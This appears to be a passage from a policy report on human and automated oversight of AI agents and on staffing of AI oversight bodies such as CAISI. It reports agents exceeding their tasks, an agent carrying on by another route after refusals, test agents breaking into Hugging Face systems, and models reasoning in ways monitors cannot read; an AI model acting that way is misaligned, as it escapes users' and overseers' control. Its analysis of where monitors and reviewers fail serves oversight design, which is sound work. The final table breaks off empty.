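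People did better in a smaller randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions one at a time let through 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Each participant saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command. People may look harder when problems turn up often, but the tasks also differed, so we can't be sure that frequency explains the gap.

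Users often avoid approval requests by writing rules that allow certain actions in advance. In the same experiment, the share of overreach that participants blocked was 25 percentage points lower among those who wrote such rules than among those who approved each action. That estimate is based on only 16 rule-writers, and the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more. Anthropic says nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written such a rule.

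Some requests also give reviewers too little information to judge them, however rested the reviewers are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often review prevents damage, because people rarely report damage that didn't happen.

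The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Approvals can rise because staff are tired or behind schedule, and a manager might mistake the rise for growing trust in the agent.

Automation bias is a different problem from tiredness, because it also affects reviewers who read the request. For example, experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed the automated tests. A break helps a tired reviewer, but a reviewer with automation bias may do better by writing down their own judgement before seeing the agent's.

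### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that overseeing agents gradually destroys the abilities the job requires. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A developer who writes database code every week will probably notice a strange deletion command, but may miss it after two years of approving an agent's code.

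Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a short, confident summary, training may produce more short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

This is a position paper and contains no measurements of either effect. Some of the research it cites comes from people who work with coding agents. Other studies are less relevant, such as one that recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Reviewers could plausibly lose skill, especially if they never do the underlying task themselves, but nobody appears to have followed overseers of agents for long enough to measure this.

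One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and expects them to authorise it. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are clearly reading them. Asking people fewer and larger questions might therefore get more of their attention.

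Systems with several agents add to reviewers' load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes "oversight saturation", in which automation bias, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill leave people unable to oversee the system. The report also notes that failures can arise from the interaction between agents. Someone who approves each agent's actions separately could miss such a failure even with unlimited time. The report is a framework for thinking about risk and doesn't measure how quickly saturation sets in.

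### Nine seconds per action

A calculation shows whether a review team can do what its procedures require. Suppose a company's AI agents take 20,000 actions a day and ten reviewers each have five hours of focused time a day. That is 50 hours in total, or 9 seconds per action. If a proper check takes 3 minutes, the team can check 1,000 actions a day, or 5 per cent. Checking every action properly would take 200 reviewers.

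Suppose also that 1 action in 2,000 is seriously wrong, which makes ten a day. A team that checks a random 5 per cent of actions and catches every error in that sample will find one serious error every two days on average. Glancing at all 20,000 actions is no better if reviewers catch only 5 per cent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions.

The team could instead use software to rank the actions by risk, then review the top 1,000 itself. Actions that delete data, spend money or send information outside the company would rank high, while reading a file would rank low. The table assumes that seven of the ten serious errors fall in the top 1,000.

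| Method | Share of errors reviewers catch among the actions they check | Serious errors found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 20,000 | 5 per cent | 0.5 |
| Check a random 1,000 | 100 per cent | 0.5 |
| Check the riskiest 1,000 | 100 per cent | 7 |
| Check the riskiest 1,000 | 60 per cent | 4.2 |
| Check the riskiest 1,000 | 13.6 per cent | 1 |

Under these assumptions, even reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would find twice as many serious errors among the riskiest actions as perfect reviewers would find in a random sample. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the person's attention. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions when there are few requests and 5 per cent when there are hundreds. A filter that hides four in ten dangerous actions but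 keeps the number of requests low would still double the share caught, from 5 to about 10 per cent.

However, selecting actions by risk still leaves three serious errors a day unreviewed. These are likely to be errors that nobody expected when setting up the ranking, or damage that builds up from many small steps. The team could use 100 of its daily checks on a random sample of the lower-ranked actions, but at this error rate the sample would turn up a serious error only about once every three months. It would find common minor errors much sooner, and these may show where the ranking is weak.

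An auditor can use the same calculation. If a company says ten people review all 20,000 actions, each reviewer has 9 seconds per action, and the auditor can ask what a reviewer does in that time.

### Two studies of review as a job

Most experiments on approval last an hour or so, but overseers do the job for months. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. They used action research, changing the work while they studied it. They held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term. If each tutor had read the required minimum of five conversations a week for twelve weeks, together they would have covered 480, or about a fifth.

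The researchers made six changes in week 9. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task after the changes. Sharing gave some of them a sense of community, yet all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact the task involved. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, there was no comparison group, and the study didn't measure whether they found more of the assistant's mistakes.

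The most useful finding for a manager is that tutors gave the assistant contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how it should behave. One tutor saw a behavior as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Software can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide who is right.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and look for errors there, focus on borderline grades, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to check.

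The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the system reached its grades, contribute something that mattered, and talk to other reviewers and to the system itself. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a theory of work design which holds that good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they drew up twelve considerations for people who design review software. The study didn't test whether reviewers catch more errors when they get what they want.

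Reviewers who choose the cases they enjoy may miss the ones that most need checking. The tutors used their filter to find the most stimulating conversations, and some workshop participants chose the pleasant answers. An oversight body could assign most cases by risk and let reviewers choose the rest, perhaps one in five.

### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies, many of them from research on other kinds of automation. Few have been properly tested with people who oversee AI agents. The table covers six that an oversight body could introduce without new technology. The costs are for the ten reviewers in the example, and the warning signs are partly based on judgement.

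| Remedy | Main cost | Warning sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on decisions per shift | Fewer checks, or more staff | Reviewers catch fewer test cases late in the shift |
| Rotation between tasks | Training time and lost familiarity | Review times fall over several weeks, though cases are as complex as before |
| Known test cases | About 2 per cent of checks, and some loss of trust | Reviewers miss errors they used to catch |
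| Authority to stop a system | Delays and some unnecessary stops | Nobody has stopped anything for months, or managers reverse most stops |
| No output targets for approvers | Slower and less predictable work | Approvals bunch together just before a deadline |
| Practice without AI | About 5 per cent of working time | Scores on unaided tasks fall |

Capping the number of decisions each reviewer makes a day is the simplest remedy and probably the most expensive. At 3 minutes a check, each reviewer makes 100 decisions a day. A cap of 60 would cut the team's total from 1,000 to 600, and the employer would need seven more reviewers to make up the difference. We don't know what the cap should be. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 requests, but those were quick approvals during other work, and careful 3-minute checks may be tiring in a different way.

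Approval rates near 100 per cent are a common warning sign, but they are easy to misread. If only 1 action in 2,000 is seriously wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.95 per cent of a random sample, nearly the same rate as someone who approves everything. Falling review times are also ambiguous, because people get faster as they learn. Managers should worry more if reviewers start spending as little time on complex cases as on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are high.

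An employer can tell a good reviewer from one who approves everything by planting test cases with known errors in the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. As in Anthropic's experiment, the test should change only the text of the request, so that approving it does no damage. If 1 check in 50 is a test, a reviewer who does 100 checks a day sees two tests a day, or about 40 a month. A reviewer who catches 32 of the 40 scores 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so one month's results are weak evidence about one person. For the whole team, with 400 tests, the margin is about 4 points.

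Test cases can also turn into surveillance. If managers use the scores to decide who gets a bonus, reviewers will learn to spot the tests instead of the errors. Managers should tell staff that tests exist and respond to a missed one with a break or a change of task. Employers should also replace the cases regularly and set a written standard for correct answers, because nobody can grade the tests without one.

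Reviewers need a control that halts the whole task, because refusing one action may not stop the agent. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. A manager can test the control by asking a reviewer to stop a harmless task and timing how long it takes. Reviewers also need a promise that nobody will punish them for an unnecessary stop. For especially dangerous tasks, the company can take the decision away from the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agent Operator declines some high-risk tasks.

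An output target gives reviewers a reason to approve, because a refusal usually takes longer to explain. Reviewers also have a reason to approve when their own project is waiting for the agent to finish. Many users of coding agents are in this position, since they are both the customer and the overseer. An oversight body should assign approval decisions to someone who gains nothing from approving, and accept that the work will take longer.

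Reviewers can practice without AI by regularly doing the underlying task themselves. One day a month would take about 50 of the team's 1,050 focused hours. Of the remedies, this one most directly addresses Bainbridge's concern, but it is also the one a busy manager is most likely to cancel, because a loss of skill may not show until something unusual goes wrong.

### Handing part of the work to AI monitors

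AI companies now rely mainly on AI monitors, often built from their own models, to oversee the agents they use internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response.

Automated monitors have advantages over tired people. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Nobody can frighten a monitor into approving something, because it has no home, career or family to threaten.

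Monitors make mistakes too. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It could also be higher, because the sample included only actions that someone had refused or that had come to light later, not those that nobody noticed. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

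The check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. If a monitor did equally well in the example above, it would raise about 80 false alarms a day and catch eight of the ten serious errors. Reviewing those 88 alerts at 3 minutes each would take one person about four and a half hours. About 1 alert in 11 would be a real problem, compared with 1 in 2,000 among all actions, which should make it easier for the reviewer to stay attentive. Another company would have to measure these rates itself, because its agents may behave quite differently.

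It is hard to measure what a monitor misses in everyday use. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's staff see only the interactions its monitor flags, and that the company could not yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in real traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Some monitors may also get worse as AI models improve. Many of them read a model's written reasoning, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6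 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs some monitors of this kind, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

A monitor also does whatever its controllers set it to do. If a company finds 88 alerts a day inconvenient, an engineer can raise the threshold until there are 20. A human reviewer told to flag fewer cases could object, resign or report the instruction to a regulator. Monitors therefore shift the pressure described in earlier sections onto the few people who can change the settings. An oversight body should log every change in a record that those people can't edit, and run the same known test cases before and after each change.

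A monitor also has to be running. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running (quoted in James Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). This is the company's estimate of its own tool's performance, but even if the estimate is wrong, a monitor can't send alerts while it is off. An auditor should ask which agents the monitor covers and on which days in the past year it was off.

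If a monitor reduces the daily review from ten people's work to one person's, a company will be tempted to cut the other nine posts. Those nine people could instead check random samples, write new test cases, investigate serious alerts and practise the underlying work. Without them, the company would depend on a monitor that nobody was checking for mistakes, and would have no trained reviewers to take over if it failed.

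## Keeping an agency staffed through dismissals, budget cuts and departures

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them after four days. It still tests models, and its technical staff have a good reputation in Washington. Its staffing troubles are the best documented of any AI oversight body's, though the reasons for some departures are disputed or unknown.

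### CAISSI's first three years

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's director stepped down at the start of 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure about a month later.

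That February, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the cuts targeted probationary staff, usually people in their first year. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. The figure of 500 was a plan, and we don't know how many people at the institute lost their jobs. The institute survived, but a June presentation from NIST (2025) listed acting heads of finance, legal affairs, facilities and standards coordination.

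The administration had also proposed cutting NIST's budget, but Congress gave the agency $1.85 billion for 2026, including $10 million for the centre, according to a letter from the AI policy group ARI (2026) and about two dozen other organisations.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

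In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and he was out within days. Accounts of his exit differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. A personnel file could therefore record his exit as a withdrawn offer, a resignation or a dismissal, so anyone counting dismissals should check the circumstances of each exit as well as the recorded reason.

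The department then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. In May, it deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA would design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work.

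The halt drew objections from both parties. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses about insecure Chinese models. The halt wasn't total, since in July the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cites that assessment in a letter.

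Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The department gave no reason, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted an official who said the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026) wrote that the White House had ousted Fall, but nobody has confirmed this. There is no good basis for attributing the resignation to intimidation.

Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't sixteen weeks later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The date of the change is unclear, but NIST's general web page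 on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026.

Losing directors and the freedom to publish probably harmed the American institute more than being renamed did. The UK government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025 and narrowed its remit, yet that institute has since had more influence than its American counterpart. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as the one from June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

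### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events earlier in 2026 support the argument about prominence. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government imposed export controls on them. Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president. A centre closer to the White House might have been part of that discussion. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister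 on AI, and the institute still finds vulnerabilities that AI companies list in their published reports.

The argument about money is weaker because Congress sets the budget, though a White House request for more money would still help. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources.

The informality of the arrangement is the most worrying part. If nobody has written down who may change a finding, staff can't tell an improper request from a normal one, and an auditor has nothing to check. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, so at least some people close to the centre expect candour to be punished. After a year, an outsider could judge the arrangement by whether the budget grew, whether reports resumed, and whether any published report displeased the administration.

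### Budgets, staff and pay at three government bodies

Congress has given the American centre $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million.

Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The two ratios imply similar UK funding, roughly $90 million and $80 million, if the first uses $15 million for the American centre and the second uses $10 million. One comparison therefore probably includes the loan and the other leaves it out.

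The table adds the European AI Office. Its staff figure and the British pay figure date from 2025, so both may have changed.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Mostly inside the European Commission's budget, so hard to compare |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 125 |
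| Pay | Federal scales, which for most scientists stop just below $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 in advertisements for technical posts | Commission scales, with many specialists on fixed-term contracts |
| Power over AI companies | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | None directly | Can demand information and impose fines |

The 125 European staff include lawyers, policy officers and people who promote the use of AI, so not all of them test models. The top British and American salaries are close at recent exchange rates, so the UK institute's larger staff is probably due more to its total budget than to higher pay per person.

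Turnover at CAISI is more damaging because the centre lacks legal power. It depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, as The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* pointed out. Staff build that goodwill through personal contact, so the centre loses some of it when they leave.

### Estimating the number of trained staff

A staff list shows how many posts an agency has filled, but not how many people can do the work without help. A simple formula gives an estimate:

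trained staff = N × exp(−dt) / (1 + dv)

N is the number of posts, and d is the yearly departure rate per filled post. Filling a vacancy takes v years, and training a newcomer takes t years. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave at any time, and that the agency has been hiring and losing people at the same rate for a while.

Suppose an agency has 30 posts and an annual departure rate of 0.40, and needs half a year to fill a post and a year to train each new hire. If F posts are filled, 0.4F people leave each year, and each departure leaves a post empty for half a year, so an average of 0.2F posts are empty. Filled and empty posts add up to 30, so 1.2F = 30 and F = 25. The 1.2 is the divisor 1 + dv, where d is the departure rate and v is the time in years to fill a post.

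Some of those 25 people are still learning. When everyone leaves at the same steady rate, the share of staff who have stayed longer than t is exp(−dt), here exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent. That leaves 17 trained people. At a departure rate of 0.15, the agency would have 28 people in post and 24 of them trained. The higher departure rate therefore leaves the agency with three fewer people in post and seven fewer who can work alone.

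### What is cheapest to improve

The table compares three improvements to the agency with 17 trained staff. Cutting the departure rate helps most, because it reduces the number of both empty posts and beginners, but it is often the hardest of the three for a manager to achieve. The costs are invented, and a real agency should replace them with its own.

| Improvement | Trained staff | Yearly cost | Cost per extra trained person |
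|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | – | – |
| Fill posts in three months instead of six | 18.3 | $150,000 for a recruiter and a standing list of vetted applicants | About $100,000 |
| Train people in nine months instead of twelve | 18.5 | $120,000 for a senior person's time on written procedures and practice cases | About $70,000 |
| Cut the departure rate from 0.40 to 0.30 | 19.3 | $900,000 for a raise of $30,000 in every post | About $350,000 |

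At these costs, training is the cheapest to improve, followed by hiring. Shortening either by a month adds about half a trained person. Making all three improvements would give the agency 22 trained people.

The raise looks even worse if the agency must fund it from a fixed budget. Suppose each post costs $250,000, so 30 posts cost $7.5 million. With the raise, the same money pays for fewer than 27 posts. The agency would have 17.3 trained people, hardly more than before, even though far fewer were leaving.

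People also leave for reasons that cost little to fix. Researchers usually want to publish, so some may leave a centre that has stopped issuing public reports. Letting them publish again would cost almost nothing. The leaver interviews described earlier should show which reasons matter most before anyone spends $900,000.

Assuming that everyone leaves at the same rate can make an estimate of trained staff too low or too high. If half the posts belong to people who never leave, and the other half turn over fast enough to keep the average at 0.40, the agency has about 19 trained people instead of 17. An overestimate is more worrying for AI oversight. If nobody leaves in the first year, because AI companies only want people the agency has already trained, the agency has just 15 trained people at the same average rate. A manager should therefore calculate separate departure rates for newcomers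 and experienced staff.

The formula also can't predict the effect of a sudden shock, such as the dismissal of everyone on probation. If that happened to the agency with 17 trained people, it would lose its eight beginners and keep everyone who could work alone. A year later it would have fewer trained people than usual, because no beginners would have finished training to replace those who left during the year. A new agency, like the AI Safety Institute in early 2025, would lose nearly everybody at once.

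### What turnover does to public services

The best evidence on mass replacement of public staff comes from Brazil, where new mayors can appoint many municipal workers. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare towns where a new party barely won the mayor's office with towns where the ruling party barely held on. Luck largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

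A new party brought new staff to several services, at managerial and lower levels. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, a companion paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party. According to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022), test scores a year after the election were about 0.08 standard deviations lower in fourth grade and 0.05 lower in eighth grade. The fourth-grade drop would move a pupil only from the middle of the class to about the 47th percentile, but that is a large loss across a whole town.

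Scores didn't fall in local schools that the municipality doesn't run, so the election probably didn't disrupt the whole town or its economy. Staff replacement is the most natural explanation for the drop, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because a new mayor could also change school budgets or policies.

Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian findings but found no effect on test scores when applying the same method to Chile. Gallegos concludes that the overall evidence points to weak negative effects. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, an earlier presentation of their study, noted that replacing staff loses knowledge of the job and the organisation but can also remove people who have become entrenched.

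Staff protections that begin only when a new leader arrives may come too late. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff before they leave office, and that this disrupts services.

Inspection is closer to AI testing than schooling is. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when their team had less experience or training, so an inspectorate that loses experienced staff probably misses more. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the same factory before, or when the supplier paid for the audit. These are correlations, and the auditors worked for private firms, but the findings suggest that an AI oversight body should keep its experienced people and move them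 between companies, so that each company regularly gets a skilled evaluator who is new to it.

Akhtari and colleagues could measure the damage because Brazilian pupils take the same standard tests whoever runs the school. Nobody scores AI evaluators this way, so if a testing centre replaced half its staff and began to miss dangerous abilities, its reports might look as thorough as before. The UK institute could help, since it already works with CAISSI. If both tested the same models separately before comparing notes, a growing gap between their findings would be an early sign that one of them had lost skill.

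### Dismissal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Since 1935, US law had allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and she sued.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Court counted the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, judge cases and sue companies as executive power.

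The decision directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections that probably won't survive. *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026) noted that Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of several of these commissions, such as those that guard against workplace discrimination and unsafe products, including toys. On the day of the FTC decision, the Court also upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Fed's distinct history. It did not settle how far the FTC ruling applies to officials appointed by department heads or to ordinary civil servants.

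The ruling changed little for CAISI's directors, who appear to have had no protection from dismissal at will, but it matters more for agencies that Congress might create. If Congress created a commission that could block dangerous AI models, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A body that only tests models and reports the results might be different, because the Court's reasoning concerned agencies that enforce the law against private parties. But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, so it is too early to rely on that distinction.

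Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, or set a minimum number of members a commission needs in order to act. Setting a minimum can backfire, since a president who dislikes a commission can leave seats empty until it has too few members to act. Outside the United States, governments can still give the heads of oversight bodies fixed terms.

Protecting ordinary staff may matter more than protecting directors. The Brazilian upheaval affected staff far below the top, and Akhtari and colleagues conclude that services suffer when the bureaucracy is exposed to politics. In early 2025 the Trump administration first targeted probationary staff, who are easiest to dismiss. A new AI body can reduce this risk by spreading its hiring over several years and borrowing some permanent staff from its parent agency, so that its staff aren't all on probation at once.

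### The case for letting elected leaders replace regulators

Many people think presidents should be able to dismiss regulators. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the ruling as confirming a power that belongs to any president, whatever their party. Voters can't remove a regulator they disagree with, and if their elected president can't either, a commission could pursue policies the public has rejected without being accountable to anyone.

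This argument is strong when a regulator has to decide how much risk the public should accept. Two competent people can agree on the odds that a model will help someone build a weapon and still disagree about whether to release it, because the choice depends on values. Voters have a fair claim to influence that choice. The power to dismiss can also help safety, since a president elected to make AI safer could use it to replace a lenient director.

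The argument is much weaker for test results, because an election can't change whether a model can break into a bank. Slaughter told NPR before the ruling that preserving the FTC's independence was vital. The dissenting justices and Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, all said that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had expected presidents to control them.

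A government can take both sides seriously by letting its leaders choose the director and set priorities while protecting the people who run the tests. CAISSI's history doesn't fit that division well. The White House replaced a director, which it had the right to do, but officials also stopped the publication of test results.

### Steadier money and better pay

The American centre got the same $10 million three years in a row, while the models it tests became far more capable. The temporary loan provides a third of this year's money, and it is risky to hire permanent staff with money that runs out in two years.

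In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously passed a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Even if the bill becomes law, it will only authorise the spending, and Congress will still have to provide the money each year.

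Multi-year funding would especially help with hiring, because an expert choosing between an AI company and a government post wants to know that the post will exist in three years. However, lawmakers would lose a yearly chance to correct an agency that does poor work. A three-year budget with a public review in the second year would be a reasonable compromise.

Kratsios told the House hearing that it is hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. A government can't match the pay of the richest AI companies, and probably doesn't need to. Many evaluators choose the work out of conviction, but they must be paid enough that they can afford to stay. Because a raise for everyone is expensive, an agency could start with the few posts whose loss would harm its work most. This may annoy other staff, so managers should publish the reasons.

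### Secondments from industry

Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. People who already know how to test models need little training, and a manager who knows when they will leave can recruit a successor in advance.

Suppose all 30 posts go to people on two-year tours, each of whom needs three months to settle in. With no gaps between tours, about 26 of the 30 are fully productive at any time, more than in either agency above. If each post is empty for six months between tours, the number falls to 21. The plan therefore depends on hiring each person before the last one leaves, which is difficult when government hiring is slow or a new administration freezes it.

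The larger problem is that someone on loan from an AI company may go easy on that company or be harsh on its rivals. Leaver's work on electricity regulators, discussed earlier, also suggests that people with short terms think more about their next job. A sensible rule would bar seconded experts from testing the models of their own company or its closest rivals, make them give up shares in AI companies, and make them wait after their secondment before working on anything they had tested. Fewer people will apply if the rule is stricter. An agency could use seconded experts mainly to design tests, and leave permanent staff to judge particular models.

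Written rules would also have helped in April 2026. A government can reasonably worry about a conflict of interest when a former Anthropic researcher is in charge of testing Anthropic's models. If the Commerce Department had published its conflict rules beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether Burns broke them. Without them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a real concern about conflicts from the administration's quarrel with his former employer.

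### Written procedures and deputies

When Fall left, Raman had to run both the centre and NIST, three weeks into his job at NIST. Every oversight body should name a deputy who already attends the director's meetings, knows the contacts at each AI company and has authority to sign decisions. Then, if a government dismisses the director, the work won't have to wait for a successor.

Written procedures help an agency keep testing AI models when technical staff leave. For each test, the agency should record how to set it up, which results are alarming, what went wrong last time and whom to call at the company. Companies release models so often that these notes will soon be out of date, so the last person to run a test should correct them the same week. Newcomers should also run a few old tests whose answers are known, because notes can't replace judgement about a strange result.

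The staff who assessed Kimi K3 published their findings in the same month that their director resigned. Technical work can evidently continue for a while without stable leadership, although a British partner helped in that case. A manager can find out how well a team would cope with losing its most experienced member by sending that person on leave for two weeks and asking the others to repeat a recent evaluation. Anything they have to phone that person to ask is missing from the team's notes.

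## Arranging decisions so that pressure on one person is not enough

Protection and legal help make overseers harder to intimidate, but some will still give in. An oversight body can also arrange its decisions so that the outcome doesn't depend on any one person. The most common way is to have several people vote, which works much better under some voting rules than others.

### Panels and voting rules

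Suppose a threatened official who decides alone has a 20 per cent chance of yielding. A five-member panel that decides by majority fails only if at least three members yield. If each member has the same 20 per cent chance of yielding, independently of the others, the panel has about a 6 per cent chance of failing.

The number of votes the panel needs makes a large difference. The table is for a five-member panel that can halt an AI system. A developer might press members not to halt a dangerous system, or a competitor might press them to halt a safe one. Members who resist the pressure vote correctly.

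| Votes needed to halt | Chance that pressure prevents a justified halt | Chance that pressure forces an unjustified halt |
|---|---|---|
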